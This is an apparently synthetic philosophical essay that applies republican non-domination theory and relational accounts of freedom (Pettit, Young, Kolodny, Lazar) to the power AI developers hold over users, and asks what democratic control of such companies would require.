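# Democratic control of powerful AI systems: what effective representation requires

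## What does it mean to be subject to arbitrary power?

Democratic control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that the people whose lives AI systems shape should share in directing and checking those who run them. At present, a few companies and governments decide how the most influential systems behave, who may use them and for what. Many arguments for changing this start from the great harm a careless or greedy company could do. Republicanism, a school of political philosophy named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, offers an argument that would hold even if every AI company behaved well. Republicans think that people are unfree whenever somebody holds unchecked power over them, even if the holder uses it kindly or never uses it. Relational theorists such as Iris Marion Young and Niko Kolodny reach a similar conclusion by asking how power shapes relationships between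 people.

### The kindly master

The standard republican example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The law allows the master to whip or confine the slave at will, but this master mostly leaves the slave alone. Is the slave free, at least to the extent that nobody interferes?

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), which still sets the terms of the debate, defines political liberty in its "negative" sense as "the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others". A person loses this liberty when other people deliberately interfere with something the person could otherwise do. Its extent depends on how much interference takes place, not on who could order more of it. Berlin accepted that a liberal-minded despot might therefore leave subjects a wide area of liberty, and that there is "no necessary connexion between individual liberty and democratic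 rule". He allowed that self-government may protect civil liberties better than other regimes do, but he took that to be a fact about how regimes tend to behave, not part of what liberty means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains why republicans find it hard to believe that freedom is non-interference. On that view, a kind master's slaves are freer than a cruel master's. They are certainly better off, but calling them "freer" sounds wrong. Worse, a slave who learns to please his master becomes freer as he gets better at it. The view has a similar implication for whole peoples. Suppose a colony wins independence from an empire that hardly ever legislated for it, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. On the non-interference view, the colonists have become less free. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, expressed the republican intuition: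 "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated."

Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the modern theory of freedom as non-domination, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he argues that anyone who walks through an open door then does so by the doorkeeper's permission. Freedom as non-domination therefore requires open doors and no doorkeeper. The historian Quentin Skinner argues in *Liberty as Independence* that we have to ask whether the chooser is a free person before we ask whether a given choice is free, because whatever an unfree person does also depends on someone else's permission, spoken or silent.

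Laborde (2025), in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency*, points out that talk of benevolent masters fits poorly with chattel slavery as people lived it, in which owners stripped human beings of rights, family and identity. Dependence was not the worst of what enslaved people suffered. It seems best to treat the kindly master as a thought experiment that removes cruelty to see whether anything wrong remains. It doesn't show how bad other kinds of dependence are, and nobody who relies on a chatbot is in a position remotely like a slave's.

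Critics since at least William Paley in 1785 have also suspected that non-domination is only non-interference with a guarantee. On this reading, the slave's problem is that the master may stop being kind, and sufficiently dependable kindness would solve it. Republicans answer that even a dependably kind master is still a master, and that the remedy is to reduce either his power or the slave's dependence on it. This reply will not persuade a reader who sees no loss of freedom when the kindness is perfectly dependable. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) gives the reply more structure by separating a concern that varies with the probability of interference from one that lasts as long as some agent has the power to interfere, however unlikely its use.

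The two schools disagree mainly about whether the second ground has any weight of its own. The examples support the view that it does, but don't prove it. The answer matters less in practice than one might expect, because the two grounds would lead to different conclusions only if the powerful were certain to remain kind. Few institutions can guarantee that, since managers leave, owners sell and governments pressure companies. A republican can still value non-interference, since few people would want to live under rules that governed every detail of their day, even if they had full control over whoever enforced them.

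### Interference, arbitrary power and domination

Interference, in Pettit's sense, includes more than force. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Keeping an option off an agenda is one way to remove it. Replacing an option usually means attaching a penalty to it, because speaking one's mind and being fired for it is a different option from speaking one's mind without penalty. Misrepresentation includes lying and manipulating how someone understands a choice. Offering a reward that a person is free to refuse is not interference, because it adds an option and leaves the others unchanged.

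Arbitrary power is the power to interfere at will, unchecked by those subject to it. It need not be capricious or unfair, although the word suggests both in ordinary English. A master's power over a slave is arbitrary even if the slave can predict the master's every mood, and unchecked power remains arbitrary even if its holder uses it only for good ends. Pettit means an arbitrary power of interference, which is a power that nobody checks. He warns against confusing this with a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a licence to do something objectionable.

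The descriptive meaning of "arbitrary" lets us look for arbitrary power by asking who can do what to whom, and who can stop them. If the word meant "unjust", we would have to settle what justice requires before we could say who is free, and a theory of freedom would become a theory of everything good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* does include injustice in the basic idea of domination that most theorists share. But in the republican sense relevant to the argument about AI, domination is being subject to another's arbitrary power, and whether a given case of it is wrong is a separate question.

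Republican theorists disagree about what counts as a check on power. Some accept any rules, procedures or goals that reliably control the power-holder and are known to everyone concerned. Others, including Pettit, want the people concerned to have control themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can frustrate her wishes tonight, but he does not dominate her because he holds the keys on her terms. The difference between the two views is large for AI, since a company under a clear, well-enforced public rulebook might satisfy the first group even if nobody outside the industry helped write the rules. Pettit's view demands more and leads to popular control, in which the people subject to a decision-maker share the power to direct and check it.

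A common objection is that if the bare ability to interfere is enough for domination, nearly everybody dominates somebody. Strong people could overpower weak ones, and any nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. The most promising answer is that domination requires the power to interfere without serious consequences for oneself. An employer who may dismiss staff at will has this power, while a nurse who would face prosecution for hurting a patient largely lacks it. Pettit accommodates this by treating domination as a matter of degree, which falls as interference becomes more difficult or dangerous for the person who might attempt it. On the same grounds, Laborde criticizes older republican writers for objecting to personal dependence as such. Everyone depends on the care of others, and the proper target is power that is both unequal and unchecked.

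### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

Republican theorists worry about domination in the basic liberties rather than in trivial choices. The basic liberties are the choices that matter for living well in a society and that all its members can enjoy at once. Pettit's examples include speaking, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs, and owning and trading under accepted rules. Nobody can have a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like, or to address a meeting whenever they want, because the choice would become impossible or pointless once others exercised it too. Traffic rules and rules of debate turn such choices into ones that everyone can have.

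The list of basic liberties also changes with technology, as Pettit notes when he compares ancient Rome with a modern society. It is an open question whether that list should include access to an AI system, and the answer probably depends on how much people come to need one for work, schooling and dealings with officials.

Pettit proposes the eyeball test to judge whether people have enough protection. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. The test depends on people's reasons, not their feelings, so a defiant person at another's mercy still fails, and timidity alone is not a failure. Protection can be incomplete, since trivial penalties hardly matter and social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful where the law does not. The test also allows unequal wealth. One citizen may fly in a private plane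 while another takes the bus, provided that the bus passenger has no need to court the other's favour.

An employer might have the power to fire workers for speaking for or against the government, but let everybody talk freely at election time. A worker who speaks is not punished, but still has good reason to be careful around that employer. The worker therefore fails the test, even though they said exactly what they wanted to say.

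Unused power shapes conduct by making people careful in this way. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, Skinner recalls the Roman historian Tacitus's account of how people under tyrants hold back remarks that might offend and endorse policies they doubt, though nobody has threatened them. Skinner's essay ties the loss of freedom to the awareness of living under such a power, whereas Pettit argues that someone can live at another's mercy without knowing it and learn only afterwards that they were unfree. On Pettit's account, the power-holder must know about the power, since nobody can use at will a power they are unaware of having. His version fits AI better, because people often cannot tell that a company has adjusted the system they rely on, or that a system is assessing them.

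### Four decisions that give power through AI

Organisations, like individuals, can dominate people, and AI gives organisations power through four decisions: whether to build a system, what rules it follows, who gets access and at what price, and where to use it on people. The rules determine what the system will discuss, what it will refuse and whose instructions prevail when they conflict. Organisations can use a system on people whether or not those people chose to deal with a machine, for instance to screen job applicants or flag benefit claims. The developer, which builds the system and sets its rules, usually makes the first two decisions and often decides who gets access. The deployer, which puts the system to use on or for other people, decides where they will meet it.

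These decisions fit the definition of interference to different degrees. A system that rejects job applicants can help an employer remove an option outright. Decisions about access are less simple. A company that offers a new tool adds an option, and one that never offered it has taken nothing away. But once people have arranged their work around the tool, cutting them off removes an option they had, and a steep price rise replaces it with a worse one. The decision to build a system is the hardest to fit, because it can change the conditions in which everybody lives without identifiably affecting any particular person's choice.

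This power is easiest to see in the rules a company sets for its AI assistant. Suppose millions of people ask one company's assistant for help with letters, illnesses, tenancies and politics, and the company rewrites the assistant's instructions overnight. The assistant might stop helping tenants draft complaints against their landlords (removal), help only those with a more expensive subscription (replacement), or answer as fluently as before but leave out the tenant's strongest legal remedy (misrepresentation). No user would have a say in the change, few would notice it, and none could reverse it.

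Suppose the company spends the same evening making the assistant more useful to tenants. The users are better off, but they depend on the company's will just as much as before, because it could have made the other change and can still make it tomorrow. This is a mild form of the kindly master's arrangement. How mild depends partly on whether a tenant has a good advice centre nearby and whether consumer law forbids the worst versions of the change. The company's own published principles offer little protection if it can rewrite them as easily as the assistant's instructions.

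Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies republican ideas to AI companies. In one real case, Victor Miller used OpenAI's ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access in order to end the bid. Hamilton grants that the ban may seem reasonable. The republican complaint is that a private company settled a question about who could stand in an election without any involvement from citizens.

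Another of Hamilton's examples is weaker. A man shopping for an engagement ring browses in private mode so that targeted advertisements will not spoil the surprise for his partner. Hamilton counts this as domination because the man changes his behaviour to get round an algorithm he cannot control. At most, he is dominated in a single choice. No basic liberty seems to be at stake, and an advertiser who might spoil a surprise gives nobody much reason for fear or deference. A case for democratic control needs examples of powers that affect speech, work or political life, more like the one OpenAI used on Miller.

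Representation means that some people speak and act for others when a decision is made. It matters here because millions of people cannot each check a company in person. It also matters because, as Skinner writes about citizens and the state in the London Review of Books, people whose wills play no part in a decision remain dependent on those whose wills do.

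## How can those who hold power be kept from dominating?

Republican political theorists rely on law to curb horizontal domination, which is one private party's arbitrary power over another, such as an employer's over staff, a husband's over a wife who cannot divorce him, or a corporation's over its customers. They rely on popular control to curb vertical domination, which is the state's arbitrary power over the people who live under it. They need both because a state strong enough to protect tenants from their landlords could also treat those tenants worse than a landlord would.

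### Protection from other private parties

Pettit sorts laws against private domination by whom they protect and who has to act. Criminal law protects everybody, and the state enforces it. The law of contract and of civil wrongs also protects everybody, but the injured person has to sue. Other laws protect people in exposed positions, such as workers, spouses and consumers. Some of these laws give them fixed rights, while others let them defend themselves by forming a union, filing for divorce or suing a company as a group.

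Legal protection is of little use to someone too poor, ill or badly informed to rely on it. Pettit therefore wants the state to provide social security, education and retraining, reliable public information and access to a lawyer. People without these things may also have to accept help or work on terms that leave them at somebody's mercy. He discusses, for example, workers whose skills a new technology has made redundant. Even if nobody wronged them, they have a complaint against a state that could help and doesn't, so a republican can call for reform without identifying a wrongdoer.

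People need the protection of law even when the powerful behave well. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. A right to divorce changes a wife's position whether or not her husband approves of it, and even if neither of them ever thinks about it. But Pettit accepts that law cannot usefully contain the power some people gain over others through gossip, bullying or mockery.

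### Three powers of the state

On Pettit's view, a state does not dominate people just by existing. Everyone has to live under some state, but this is the unplanned result of a long history, and no agent keeps it that way. Whether a particular state dominates people depends on how it makes and applies its laws. *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* considers whether a state's benefits could justify its power, and concludes that republicans should instead ask whether the state's will dominates people, which only their control over the state can prevent. No citizen can have that control alone, since citizens disagree about what the law should be. They have to control the state together, in a way that also protects each individually.

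In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit separates three powers that would make a state dominating.

Corralling power is a state's power to force people to live within its borders or to stop them from leaving. A constitutional right to leave removes this power, so long as citizens uphold the right. But the right does not guarantee that people who want to leave have somewhere to go, because their state cannot make any other state admit them.

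A state has discriminatory power when it can treat individuals however it likes, without having to treat like cases alike. Even a state with open borders could send tax inspectors only to newspapers that criticise it. The remedy is the rule of law, which requires laws to be general, fairly stable, publicly known and possible to follow, and requires different agencies to interpret them in the same way. Officials who judged their own compliance could ignore these requirements, so Pettit thinks the rule of law probably also requires divided powers and, at the least, independent courts.

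Discretionary power is the power to choose which uniform laws to impose. A government might let everyone leave the country and apply a night-time curfew to ministers and bakers alike, but still have decided on the curfew without regard to what anyone else thought. The remedies are elections, which let people choose their legislators, and contestation, which means challenging a decision before a body that can change it, such as a court. Pettit also counts media criticism and street protests as contestation, and these work mainly by putting pressure on such bodies.

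Pettit prefers that judges, election organisers and the people who set interest rates be appointed under strict transparency rules, because elections would tempt them to please a faction. He wants legislators to be elected because elections remind citizens that the authorities are their servants, not because voters reliably pick the best people. Elections also give everyone who sincerely takes part a reason to defend free speech and free information, without which no one could campaign.

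These reasons help with a puzzle that Simpson (2017) raises in a footnote to *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Suppose somebody could accurately infer people's political preferences from their searches, browsing records and social media posts, and turn them into policy, giving each person equal weight. If the public also stood ready to resist a government that ignored the results, Pettit's conditions for popular control would seem to be met without an election. However, such a public would get little practice in organising, arguing or removing anyone from office, so it is hard to see how it would stay ready to resist. It would also need some way to check whoever read the data.

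### The tough-luck test

Pettit proposes a tough-luck test for whether people have enough control over the state, while the eyeball test sets the standard for relations between private parties. His example is a decision to build a prison in somebody's backyard. Someone will object wherever the prison goes. The system passes the test if those who object have good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck and need not reflect officials' hostility or indifference to them. They have that reason if officials work under an adequate system of popular control in which everyone shares equally.

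The test does not require officials to have pure motives. A minister may dislike the people who live near the site and enjoy spoiling their view, but the system still passes if its proper operation would have put the prison there anyway. It can also pass without the residents believing that it does, since they could be wrong about why they lost. Residents who accept that they were unlucky can still carry on campaigning against the prison.

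If planners instead considered only districts where few people vote, the residents would have good reason to suspect indifference, however politely the planners treated them. The same is true of a minority that loses every vote. Pettit requires the system to be equally responsive to every group, which an equal vote alone does not guarantee.

A fair lottery would leave the prison's site to luck, but it would give nobody any control. The tough-luck test is therefore best understood as a way to tell whether people share control adequately, not as a substitute for sharing it. It is also hard to apply, because residents rarely know what officials without ill will would have decided. Pettit offers the test as a standard and leaves open whether real institutions could meet it.

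### Would a people that can check the state dominate everyone?

If the people are strong enough to check the state, they may also be strong enough to do as they like to any one person. Simpson argues that this makes republican freedom impossible.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is at the mercy of both kind masters, since a change of heart by either would be enough. In the other version, all three masters are kind. Simpson thinks they still dominate the slave as a group, because it would still be sensible for him to stay on their good side, and only their goodwill restrains them, which republicans have always said is not enough.

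Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well that higher castes use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he need not fear a lone attacker. But if an angry Brahmin looks for an accomplice, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders. Simpson then imagines that all the villagers have come to reject caste, and the man fetches his water without thinking of danger. Simpson argues that, by Pettit's own principles, the man is still unfree, because only the villagers' beliefs have changed.

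Simpson argues that republicans cannot reply that a collection of people with no shared plan has no power to dominate anybody, because they need unorganised citizens to have power over the state. No citizen can resist a government alone, but citizens together have the power to do so even before they organise. In the same way, holidaymakers on a beach have the power to rescue a swimmer by forming a human chain before anyone has linked arms. If unorganised groups do have such powers, then groups that could dominate us are everywhere. If they don't, then the people cannot control the state, and the state dominates everyone.

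Having an equal say in a group does not keep the group from dominating a member. If a gang turns on one of its members, having had an equal say does not make him any safer.

Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is to stand as another person's inferior, makes a similar objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that if everyone else, individually and in groups, were set on encroaching on you, they would succeed, so domination in the republican sense seems inescapable. He adds that a people able to check the state could harm anyone it chose merely by ceasing to restrain it.

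### Pettit's two replies

In reply, Pettit first distinguishes an agent that can interfere, such as an employer who can fire staff at will, from a group that might form. Strangers who might one day conspire against you have no power over you yet, and are a worry only in proportion to how likely they are to do so.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain what would turn strangers into a group with real power. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of the many people who live nearby could overpower her. Even if two of them wanted to, they could not act together unless each knew what the other wanted and both could see a way to do it, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out what the other wants is risky, because in a healthy society anyone who suggests an assault to a neighbour is likely to end up isolated.

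Sometimes these conditions are already in place, as in Lovett and Pettit's example of an African American who enters a café in a southern state in the early twentieth century. All the other customers are white, and they all know that if one of them orders the newcomer out, the rest will join in. Those customers dominate the newcomer even if they all keep quiet. In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) use game theory to argue that a well-ordered republic can help citizens overcome the obstacles to acting together against officials, without giving every chance group of people the ability to act against an individual.

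The other reply concerns what kind of group the people are. Pettit contrasts a plan-making body with a plan-taking team. A local council is a plan-making body because it can work out a new response to whatever danger arises on the roads, in schools or at the beach. The lifesavers it hires are a plan-taking team, with ready responses to a limited set of emergencies, such as a current that carries a swimmer out to sea.

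Pettit thinks the people in a democracy are a team of this second sort. Their constitution gives them ready plans for electing legislators, challenging the government and amending the constitution itself, but no plan for picking on an individual. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road can avoid collisions together but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. They also have no plan for abandoning the rules all at once, which is Pettit's answer to Kolodny's point about lifting the check.

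I think the claim that domination is everywhere fails because a group that can act differs from one that merely might. Simpson tests a group's power by asking what would happen if all its members willed to interfere "by coordinating". This assumes coordination, which two strangers near a park would find difficult.

The distinction between having joint power and being able to gain it is less reassuring for small groups, since the three masters could easily agree to act together. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave may have good reason to fear them, but attribute this to the chance that they will gain joint power, and deny that they dominate him yet. The slave would have to be equally careful either way. Anyone designing institutions should therefore treat a group that could easily gain joint power much like one that already has it, whether the group is three masters in a household or three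 suppliers in a market.

The reply about plan-taking teams shows that the people can have the power to check the state without having the power to dominate individuals, but it does not rule out that they could do harm. Pettit says that lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, so the safety of a team with fixed plans depends on what those plans allow. Voting is one of the people's ready plans, and a majority can use it to elect a party that promises to strip a minority of its rights.

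Pettit would entrench basic liberties and the means of popular control, for instance by requiring more than a simple majority in a referendum to change them. He concedes that a people might act outside its constitution, as Americans did when they adopted theirs in 1787, and might then leave some group unprotected. He regards this as a danger to weigh by its probability rather than as domination that already exists, though the distinction may matter little to a minority with hostile neighbours.

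Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue, which includes people's willingness to leave one another alone when nothing forces them to. He returned to the dispute in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019). Pettit agrees that law cannot prevent domination unless people are brave enough to assert their rights and cooperative enough to share in control, and Lovett and Pettit accept that popular control may fail where governments intimidate citizens or citizens stop caring. The two sides still disagree about whether virtue itself protects people or only sustains the institutions that do. On either view, a right to challenge the powerful does little unless people are willing and able to use it.

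### The three powers in an AI company

Pettit applies the three powers to states and lists corporations among the private parties that law should restrain. Applying the powers to an AI developer extends his theory further than he does, but it is useful because it shows how a company could give up one of these powers and keep the others.

A charity that advises tenants might run its casework on one developer's AI assistant for three years, store its case notes there, and adapt the assistant to local housing law.

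The developer has something like corralling power if the charity cannot move its notes and settings to another system. The charity could cancel at any time, but it would lose three years of work. This power is much weaker than the power to close a border, and the remedy is a right to move one's data, together with a rival service worth moving to. That remedy would not help tenants whose housing office uses the same system to rank their repair requests, because they never signed up for it and cannot cancel.

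Suppose the charity criticises the developer in public, and the developer suspends the charity's account for "unusual activity". A landlords' association that uses the assistant in much the same way keeps its access. The developer is exercising discriminatory power, because it treats similar customers differently. The remedy would be to publish rules that treat such customers alike, give reasons for each suspension, and allow appeals to someone who does not answer to the company's managers.

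The developer could accept all these remedies, restore the account and then announce that its assistant will no longer help anyone in a dispute between landlord and tenant. The rule is clear, it applies to everybody, and unhappy customers can leave with their data, but tenants had no part in making it. The developer still has discretionary power, which neither a right to leave nor equal treatment removes. By analogy with the state, the remedy would be to give affected people a say in choosing who sets such rules and a body where they could contest the rules.

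The new rule would also fail the tough-luck test, which covers indifference as well as ill will. The developer may bear tenants no ill will, and its lawyers may simply have warned that housing advice could get it sued. But nothing required the developer to give any weight to tenants' interests when it decided, so tenants have no reason to think that a process they shared in would have produced the same rule, even if the rule is sensible.

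A republican could accept all of this and still deny that the developer needs separate popular control. A democratic state can forbid companies from trapping their customers' data, punish unfair suspensions and even require assistants to offer housing advice, and the tenants already share control of that state. Whether existing law does enough is a separate question. On this view the developer is like a landlord, who may be powerful but must follow rules that other people make.

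The opposing view is that a developer is making something close to law when its rules determine what help millions of people can get with their work, health or legal rights. Republicans demand more of a state than of a landlord because a state's rules reach everyone, few people can escape them, and no higher authority protects people from it. An AI developer could come to share the first two features, and it would share the third wherever governments were unable or unwilling to control it. Should such a company be treated as a private party that the law must restrain, or as a kind of government that the people under its rules must control?

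## What do relational accounts of freedom add?

Relational accounts of freedom judge power by the relationships it creates between people, as well as by its results. They start from the relationship between those who make a decision and those who live with it, so they do not first have to settle whether an AI developer is more like a landlord or a government. They also cover some wrongs in which no one interferes with another person's choices.

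The two relational theorists who matter most here are Iris Marion Young, who wrote mainly about justice, and Niko Kolodny, who writes mainly about hierarchy. Young holds that to be free, people need to share in deciding the conditions under which they act. For Kolodny, the relevant freedom is having no other individual as one's master, so a solitary hermit has it in full.

### Young on domination and oppression

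Young thinks a good life has two parts. People develop and use their abilities and express their experience, and they take part in determining what they do and under what conditions. In her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, she builds on these values to define oppression as "the institutional constraint on self-development" and domination as "the institutional constraint on self-determination" (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024, *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*).

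In Young's sense, people live under domination when others can set the conditions under which they act and they cannot do the same in return. Others may set these conditions directly, by giving orders, or indirectly, through the wider effects of what they do. Young concludes that "thorough social and political democracy is the opposite of domination".

Young's definition of domination is broader than Pettit's. The decision to build an AI system is hard to describe as interference, but it easily fits Young's definition because whoever makes that decision sets conditions under which other people act. Under such a broad definition, however, domination exists almost everywhere, and Wielinga and Buijsman leave open how much influence over people's actions it requires.

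In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014, a reprint of an earlier chapter), Young accepts that most people lack significant power over the conditions of their lives, since most workplaces are undemocratic and few people take a direct part in public decisions. She traces oppression to the ordinary workings of a well-intentioned society, including its habits, stereotypes, markets and office rules. Most of the people who sustain it are simply doing their jobs. An oppressed group therefore need not have a matching group of oppressors, although some other group is always privileged in relation to it.

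Oppression takes five forms, and a group that suffers any one of them is oppressed. In exploitation, one group's labour steadily benefits another. Marginalisation shuts people out of useful participation in social life. Cultural imperialism makes a dominant group's experience pass for the norm. The other two are violence and powerlessness, and powerlessness is the closest of the five to domination.

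Many people in a modern workplace exercise some power. A middle manager, for example, cannot set company policy but can give orders under it. The powerless take orders and rarely give them, have little chance to develop skills or use their judgment, and do not get the respect that professionals can expect.

An engineer at an AI company may lead a team and learn on the job but have no say in what the company builds, which is domination in Young's sense. A contractor who labels violent images for the same company may neither lead a team nor learn on the job. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) describes data workers who filter such material with little or no psychological support, while automated systems reward them by the number of tasks they finish. Giving the engineer a vote on company policy would not change the contractor's situation.

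Oppression can also persist when domination ends. Wielinga and Buijsman point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants have been able to develop algorithms on their own authority, without involving the citizens the algorithms affect. If an elected government had ordered the same systems, they argue, at least some of those citizens would have been indirectly involved, and the systems would not dominate them. But a system that sent police after people because of a stereotype would still oppress them. Indirect involvement seems too weak to rule out domination, though, because one vote in a general election gives a benefit claimant very little say in choosing a fraud-detection tool.

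As Naudts presents Young's later work on democracy, self-determination requires that each person have an effective opportunity to take part in the procedures and institutions that govern their surroundings. A formal opportunity that few people could use would not be enough.

### Kolodny on subordination

Kolodny (2023) argues that much of our political thinking rests on a claim that no one should stand above or below anyone else. His argument works by elimination. He divides the claims that political philosophers usually rely on into two kinds: claims on others to improve our situation, and claims on others to leave our bodies, and perhaps our property, alone. He then looks for familiar convictions that neither kind can explain.

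Relational accounts mainly add the claim that a state's power over people needs a special justification. Wilson (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book of that name, tests this by imagining an ideal state that gives everyone all the help they could claim and uses force only in justified defence. No one could complain that this state denied them help or used force wrongly, yet its power still seems to need justification. Kolodny thinks this is because the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", who have vast power over us that we cannot escape.

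Kolodny uses "subordination" to mean standing as an inferior to another natural person. It can arise from being under someone's power, in which case it overlaps with domination. It can also arise from having less power than someone else over third parties, or from getting less regard, such as respect and courtesy, without deserving less.

*Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) gives examples of both extra kinds. In a society without taxis, drivers sometimes offer lifts to hitchhikers, but out of prejudice they never stop for Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choice, yet white hitchhikers have a power that Black hitchhikers lack. In another society, the law prescribes harsher and more condemning punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people. Even if the two punishments deter equally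 well, so that everyone is equally safe, the law still ranks some people below others.

An AI assistant might give fuller answers to people who write in a standard dialect, or it might help everyone equally well but address some of them with less respect. Pettit's definition of interference would cover few of these cases.

Kolodny insists that only natural persons can be superiors or inferiors. Ranking a person below an organisation would be "a kind of category mistake", because people and organisations do not belong to the same hierarchy. A user cannot be the inferior of a company as such, but can be the inferior of the people who make its decisions. There may be no single superior, as in a caste system, where each member of a higher caste is a superior of those in lower castes.

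Many inequalities of power are harmless, which Kolodny explains by what he calls tempering factors. An inequality is less objectionable when it arises only in chance encounters, applies only at certain times or in certain roles, lets the stronger person command only certain things, or is easy to escape. Once power passes a certain threshold, it must also be "depersonalised", meaning that its holder must serve reasons anybody would have, such as the public interest, and use no more discretion than those reasons require. Past a higher threshold, the people subject to the power must also have equal influence over its use.

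Flight attendants and professors reach only the lower threshold. A passenger has a complaint about an attendant who enforces the rules corruptly, but not about one who gives orders for everyone's safety. Kolodny thinks at least the upper levels of the state reach the higher threshold. This settles whether officials could avoid subordinating citizens without giving them equal influence, which his 2023 book had left open.

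Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, objects that Kolodny never explains why hierarchy is bad in itself. People have a claim to better lives because they have an interest in flourishing, but Kolodny names no similar interest that would ground the claim against inferiority. It is also unclear why being under someone's power and receiving less respect should count as one kind of wrong. Kolodny's main defence is that, without this claim, we would have to give up firm convictions about matters such as corruption and discrimination. That defence is weaker for AI than for caste, because few people have settled convictions about AI.

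### Equality as a relationship

Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler, whose views are close to Young's and Kolodny's, made relational equality a prominent ideal in essays of 1999 and 2003. They were responding to philosophers who treated equality as a question of how much of some good each person gets. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes the ideal as a society whose members recognise one another as moral equals and whose institutions reflect and support that equality. If a company gave every citizen free access to the same AI assistant, access would be distributed equally, but a handful of people would still decide what the assistant tells everyone else.

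Kolodny belongs to this tradition, but he disagrees with relational egalitarians who object to hierarchy because it prevents a valuable relationship between equals. He thinks the objection doesn't depend on the value of that relationship, since you can object to being a stranger's inferior even if the two of you will never be any closer. Wilson replies that good relationships assure vulnerable people that others will not try to subordinate them, so fellow citizens may owe one another more than the absence of hierarchy. On Wilson's view, an AI developer would have to do more, because people can gain that sort of assurance only from how the developer behaves over time.

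### Where Pettit and Kolodny disagree

Pettit and Kolodny both take slavery and caste as their clearest cases. Pettit grants that such examples cannot settle whether he or Kolodny is right, because too many things are wrong with slavery. The harder tests are cases where the victim notices nothing, the wrongdoer is an organisation, or the powerful person means well.

Pettit holds that someone can be dominated without knowing it. He reads Kolodny as making subordination depend on how people experience an inequality. On this reading, subordination can arise in three ways: the stronger person uses the power; the stronger person endorses it, for instance by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate; or the weaker person submits, by feeling or showing fear of the power or gratitude for its restraint. Pettit adds that the weaker person must "presumably" notice when the stronger one uses the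 power. Kolodny's own examples do not obviously require this, since the Black hitchhiker is worse placed than the white one even if neither sees whom the drivers pick up.

Some republican theorists think that feelings matter to freedom. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) argues that members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers can be unfree because they believe they are, if they have good grounds for thinking the danger likely.

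The disagreement about organisations affects whom a complaint should be directed at. Pettit can say that an AI company dominates its users, and that this remains true even if all its managers are replaced. Kolodny has to identify the people behind the company's decisions. This prevents executives from using the company to avoid personal responsibility, but it is difficult when several committees have each made small changes to a rule.

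In Young's account, oppression does not require a wrongdoer, and some republican theorists have moved toward this view. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination is structural and should be distinguished from power that someone gains by chance. On this view, a mugger in a park has power for a moment but does not dominate the victim unless that power reflects a lasting inequality between them. Pettit, by contrast, thinks that the mugger does dominate the victim.

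Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that Gädeke's version avoids the objection that everyone dominates everyone, because it no longer counts the bare ability to interfere as domination. Kolodny replies that it avoids the objection by describing hierarchy instead of domination, and that it is odd to call the people at the top dominators when some of them may have no power to affect those below.

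Accounts that object to subordination and accounts that object to domination differ most sharply over goodwill. Pettit uses the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. He argues that if the problem is subordination, Torvald can end it by wishing Nora well and regretting his power. Nora can also end it by refusing to be cowed, and she can blame herself if she doesn't. If the problem is domination, Pettit argues, somebody has to limit what Torvald can do.

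This makes subordination look easier to cure than it is, even on Pettit's reading. Using power, endorsing it and submitting to it are each enough for subordination, so goodwill removes the wrong only if both Torvald and Nora change. If Torvald stops using and endorsing his power but Nora is grateful for his restraint, she still submits. Nora's defiance would not stop Torvald from using his power or enjoying it. Pettit is still right that such a cure requires no law and lasts only as long as their attitudes do.

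### One value or three?

Lazar would rather do without the idea of non-domination. He thinks that ruling out every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and that the idea combines several concerns that explain more when kept separate. Kolodny similarly calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of concerns about hierarchy and about protection from invasion.

Lazar divides non-domination into three values. He uses "negative liberty" to mean protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Relational equality is the ideal that Anderson and Scheffler defend. Collective self-determination is the shared power to shape social structures that would otherwise form our lives without our choosing them.

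Each of the three supports a different objection to one person, A, having power over others. If A has power over B, B is at risk of wrongful interference, and A and B presumably stand in a hierarchy. If A has power over B, C and D, the four are presumably not governing themselves together. A good enough purpose can outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks something regrettable remains even then.

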